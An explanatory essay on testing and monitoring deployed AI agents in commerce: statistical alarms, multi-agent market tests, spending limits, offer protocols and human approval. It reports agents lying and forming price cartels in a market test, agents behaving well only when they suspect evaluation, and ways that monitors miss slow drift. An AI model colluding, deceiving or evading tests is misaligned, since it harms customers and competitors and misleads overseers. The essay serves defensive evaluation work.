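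If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day could therefore pass this test and still fail in 100 of them. It takes 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. If the firm rewrites the prompt to fix a failure, it has a new agent and should start counting again.

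### Why the trials are not independent

The calculation treats every trial as an independent draw from the conversations the agent will have, but test sets rarely meet that assumption. If the 300 conversations are ten versions each of 30 scenarios, and the agent either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the firm has in effect run only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Tau-bench's consistency measure, pass^k, doesn't solve this, because repeating a task gives no information about tasks outside the test.

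After launch, one failure can make others more likely, because customers reuse tricks that worked, agents rely on mistaken notes, and copies of a model share its weak spots.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shared errors also affect monitoring, because firms often have one model check another's work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so the monitor should come from a different model family. His evidence comes from hacking incidents, but a shop has the same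 problem if its refund agent and refund checker run on the same model.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) suggests treating a deployed agent's conversations as one connected process. The firm then has to keep checking whether the agent's behaviour has changed since the test.

### An alarm that stays valid however often one looks

If a firm runs an ordinary significance test on each week's conversations, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an acceptable agent has a 93% chance of setting off at least one in a year. "Anytime-valid" statistical methods limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, however often the firm checks the results.

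Suppose the firm can accept a failure rate of 1% and fears a rate of 3%. It starts a score at 1 and updates it after every conversation:

- after a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3;
- after a success, it multiplies the score by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

Each number is how many times likelier that result is at the feared rate than at the accepted one. The firm raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. Three failures in a row at the start would trigger it, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. After 100 successes, the score is down to 0.13, and triggering the alarm would take five failures in a row.

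If the true rate is 1%, the next conversation multiplies the score by an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because with a higher chance they could average more than $1 by stopping at $20, which is impossible in fair games. By this result, called Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the firm checks the score after every conversation for years.

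If the true rate is 3%, the score grows by about 1.3% per conversation on a logarithmic scale, which suggests it will take about 230 conversations on average to reach 20. The true average is closer to 260 because the last failure usually carries the score past 20. The firm can check a random sample rather than every conversation. If its staff review 100 a day, they will typically catch the problem within three days.

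The same idea works within a single conversation. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a similar score that software can check after each search or tool call, to stop the agent or call a person before the agent gives a risky answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes another, E-valuator, which uses a second model's running estimate of whether the agent will succeed. If the developer estimates the alarm threshold from past data, the alarm can react sooner, but E-valuator's strict guarantee weakens.

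The guarantee still holds when conversations are linked in some ways. It requires only that each conversation has at most a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier ones. A trick that spreads among customers breaks this condition, but the firm would presumably want an alarm in that case.

### What the alarm can miss

In this example, the score tends to rise only if the failure rate is above about 1.8%, so an agent that fails 1.5% of the time would probably never set off the alarm, even though that rate is worse than the firm accepts. The firm can run several scores with different feared rates and average them, which keeps the guarantee but makes the alarm slower for any one rate.

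A long record of good performance also delays the alarm. After 10,000 conversations at a 1% failure rate, the score is so close to zero that if the rate jumped to 3%, the score would take more than 7,000 further conversations to reach 20. CUSUM, a classic remedy, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to monitor agents.

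An alarm that resets will eventually go off falsely, so the firm chooses how rare to make false alarms. A threshold of one million guarantees an average of at least a million conversations between them, or 100 days at 10,000 conversations a day. The alarm would still catch a jump from 1% to 3% after about 1,100 conversations, which is less than three hours at that rate.

All of this depends on reliable labels of failure. If the checker wrongly marks 2% of good conversations as failures, an agent with an acceptable 1% failure rate appears to fail about 3% of the time, and the alarm will almost certainly go off. If the checker misses two thirds of real failures, an agent that fails 3% of the time appears to fail only 1% of the time, which is acceptable. Software can reliably label a refund that breaks a written rule, but it takes a person or a good second model to spot an invented policy. A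 customer may not complain about a bad answer for weeks. If an agent slightly overpays suppliers, perhaps nobody will ever label that a failure.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. When several agents share a job, it is hard to work out which one was at fault, even afterwards. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research in which automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in only 14.2%.

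Slow change is harder to detect when the firm has no fixed standard to compare against. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that kept learning from each other. A monitor that compared their behaviour with a fixed early period raised repeated false alarms, because the agents were changing for good reasons. A monitor that used the latest 200 steps as its baseline avoided these. But when one agent's behaviour deteriorated and it gave a stock phrase in up to 75% of its answers, this monitor caught the change if it happened over 10 steps and mostly missed it if it took 800.

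Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. A firm can avoid part of it by setting fixed standards for measures that should never drift, such as the share of refunds that break the rules. But the baseline for prices has to move with the market, so a supplier that learns to raise its prices slowly could raise the baseline too.

### Testing a whole market

Some failures only appear when agents interact. A pricing agent that behaves well alone may stop competing once it has rivals, and reviewers couldn't detect this by labelling conversations one at a time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system of agents over many rounds, in conditions close to real use. They suggest starting with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then making the test more realistic. Testers can also add faults, such as late replies or corrupted results,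 to see whether the other agents contain the damage or spread it.

For agents that trade, such a test needs many copies of the firm's own agent, because copies can settle on a high price without discussing it. It also needs a mix of models, because real rivals differ and some differences weaken collusion. The runs must be long enough for agents to fill their memories and for counterparties to learn their habits. Testers can compare prices with the competitive level, and they can force one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, to see whether the others punish it. They should also record who gains and which model each side used, because the participants in Project Deal did not seem to notice that weaker agents got them worse prices.

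These tests are expensive, and they give fewer independent observations than they seem to. Two thousand emails from 20 simulated markets are closer to 20 trials than to 2,000, because what happens in a market depends on what happened there earlier. If a firm sees no cartel in any of the 20, cartels could still form in up to about 15% of markets, by the 3/*n* rule. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states also grows very quickly with the number of agents, so testers usually simplify the market and lose some realism.

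A firm also can't install its rivals' private agents in its own test. It can build stand-ins, but the results depend on how well it guesses the way those agents behave. A marketplace can do better by requiring its sellers to enter their agents in a joint test. Some agents may still behave well only when they suspect a test. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by telling the same agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is watching.

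Developers still publish few results of this kind. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of only two sets of multi-agent tests in developers' system cards: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. The Arena exposed a problem that a test of one agent would probably have missed. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, and Claude then began to lie and form cartels in the Arena. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8, though Andon Labs, which runs the test, still saw some cartels, but fewer. A developer that trains a model to resist exploitation should therefore also test whether the model has become more likely to exploit others.

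### Limits outside the model

A spending limit in the payment software holds no matter how the agent behaves. The mandatory price check in Anthropic's office shop worked similarly.

Such limits cover only what the software can check. Liu's software guard prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the agent revealed its principal's limit as often as before because the guard did not check its messages. A different safeguard, a set of instructions for the agent, reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. A firm that counted only breaches would have missed the fall in deals.

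A limit must also be up to date. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. This example is invented, but the problem also appeared in Liu's simulations, where principals sometimes tightened their limits during a negotiation and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards satisfied only the old limit. Software should therefore check the limit at the moment of payment.

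Monitoring should cover totals as well as single payments, since an agent can stay under a $500 limit by splitting a $900 order into two payments. Marketplaces can add circuit breakers, which slow or pause trading when, for example, many sellers raise their prices together. Reid and colleagues advise keeping some triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But circuit breakers also stop honest trade, such as when sellers all raise their prices because their costs have gone up.

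### Rules for making offers

A marketplace can restrict the offers agents make, rather than checking only the final deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, each agent valued its favourite good twice as much as the other good, and the agents had different favourites. Giving each agent all of its favourite produced the highest total value, and splitting both goods evenly produced 75% of that.

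Albayaydh and Zhao tested three kinds of negotiation, running 30 trials of each with two small open models. The agents talked freely, made offers in a fixed format, or made offers in that format while software checked each message before delivering it. The software sent back messages that broke the rules, such as an offer after the deadline.

| | Free talk | Fixed format | Fixed format, checked |
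|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: reached a deal | about 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of possible value in those deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Spread (standard deviation, in points) | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout: reached a deal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of possible value in those deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |
| Spread (standard deviation, in points) | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The checks made results more consistent for both models, though only slightly for Llama 4 Scout. The evidence that the fixed format produced more deals is weak, because 30 deals in 30 trials hardly differ from a 97% deal rate. By the 3/*n* rule, that perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%. The checks also did little to help the agents find better deals, and the smaller model got close to what an even split would have given it.

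This suggests that protocols are better at preventing invalid offers than at improving valid ones. They also make agents less flexible, because a buyer can't offer faster payment in return for a lower price if the format has no field for payment dates. And two firms can interpret the same field differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July.

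### When honest bidding is the best strategy

Economists can sometimes design rules so that nobody gains by being dishonest. They call such rules strategy-proof. One example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who bid less than the item is worth to them risk losing it and don't pay any less if they win, while those who bid more risk winning it at a loss.

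Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether agents bid honestly in such an auction. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and each model took part in 30 auctions. When Llama 4 Scout played the bidder with the highest value, it bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The mathematical guarantee still held, since 90 was always the best bid, but it did not ensure that a model would bid 90.

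The right bidder won all 60 auctions anyway, because every bid was above 65. A firm that checked only who won would have rated the two models equally. But against a rival that valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth buying, and against a rival that valued it at 95, a bid of 100 would have won it for 5 more than it was worth. Testers therefore need to compare each bid with the value the agent was given, and to vary the rivals' values so that mistakes change the outcome.

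Newer and larger models may well do better than these two. Still, markets that match people with places instead of selling goods provide similar evidence. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) simulated a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places. In some runs the agents negotiated freely, and in others they submitted rankings and a fixed procedure assigned the matches. The fixed procedures generally produced more efficient results. The results were also generally more stable, meaning that fewer pairs preferred each other to the matches they got.

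The agents also ranked their options honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more honest under strategy-proof procedures than under other procedures. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that the theory is a useful but incomplete guide, so a marketplace that adopts a strategy-proof rule still has to test whether agents bid honestly under it.

The second-price rule also doesn't stop bidders from colluding. If the agent that values the item at 65 agrees to stay out, the agent that values it at 90 pays only 40.

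### Asking a person first

Many firms will want a person to approve large or unusual deals. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users allow an action, block it or require approval each time. For example, an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention when an agent asks too often, so its coding product can instead show them the whole plan for approval before work starts.

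A purchasing agent could ask its principal to approve a plan before it negotiates, showing its opening offer, its limit and the point at which it will walk away. This takes less of the principal's time than approving every message. But the plan may no longer suit a negotiation that has changed direction, so the agent may need approval again during a long task.

Approval also takes a lot of work at scale. If 2% of 10,000 daily conversations need it and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take nearly seven hours a day. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer, and pausing less important agents or adding staff when requests exceed it. They also suggest secretly planting errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. The 3/*n* rule applies to people too, so a team that catches all 30 planted errors might still miss one in ten.

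Reviewers can lose the skill to judge deals if they only approve an agent's work, so Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people. Small overpayments can also add up in deals below the review threshold, because nobody reviews those deals.

### Retesting after a change of model

A new model can change how an agent bargains without causing any visible error. Albayaydh and Zhao warn against swapping models without repeating the tests, because the two models they tested behaved so differently under the same auction rules. A firm can run the old and new models on the same set of cases and compare their prices, the truth of their statements and how often they complete the task. Comparing them case by case takes fewer trials than testing each on separate cases, because both models face cases of the same difficulty.

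The firm should give the new model a copy of the agent's real notes, which it may take more literally than the old model did. After switching models, the firm also needs to restart its alarm and, as Yao Xie points out, may have to rebuild any guarantees based on the old model's data.

Counterparties can also change while the model stays the same, so Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly to match current conditions.

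### What official guidance asks for

The fullest official treatment of these problems so far is the report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026. It describes controls that firms can choose from according to the harm a failure could do. It does not bind firms or commit the Australian government to any policy. For the risks of single agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including a 2026 framework from Singapore and advice from Australia's cyber security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

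The Australian report sorts systems by who can set the rules. A firm that runs every agent itself can log their actions, limit their permissions and shut them all down. When several firms trade on a marketplace, the marketplace has to watch for collusion and supply some of the controls, such as joint tests, a common log and cooling-off periods before deals become final. On the open internet, nobody can impose shared rules, so the report advises firms to treat every counterparty as untrusted and give their agents few powers.

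Firms can easily misjudge which of these situations they are in. An airline may think it runs every agent in its customer service, but once a passenger sends an agent of their own, the airline is dealing with software it doesn't control. The report therefore recommends giving each agent a lasting identity and a named person accountable for it, and recording its actions in enough detail to reconstruct a failure.

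These records would be more useful if firms shared them. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while firms don't disclose the subtler ones they find themselves. Testing has a similar gap. Anthropic wrote in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that each developer uses its own methods to measure how well its agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results. It called for standards bodies to maintain shared benchmarks, which would let a firm compare two suppliers' agents before choosing one.
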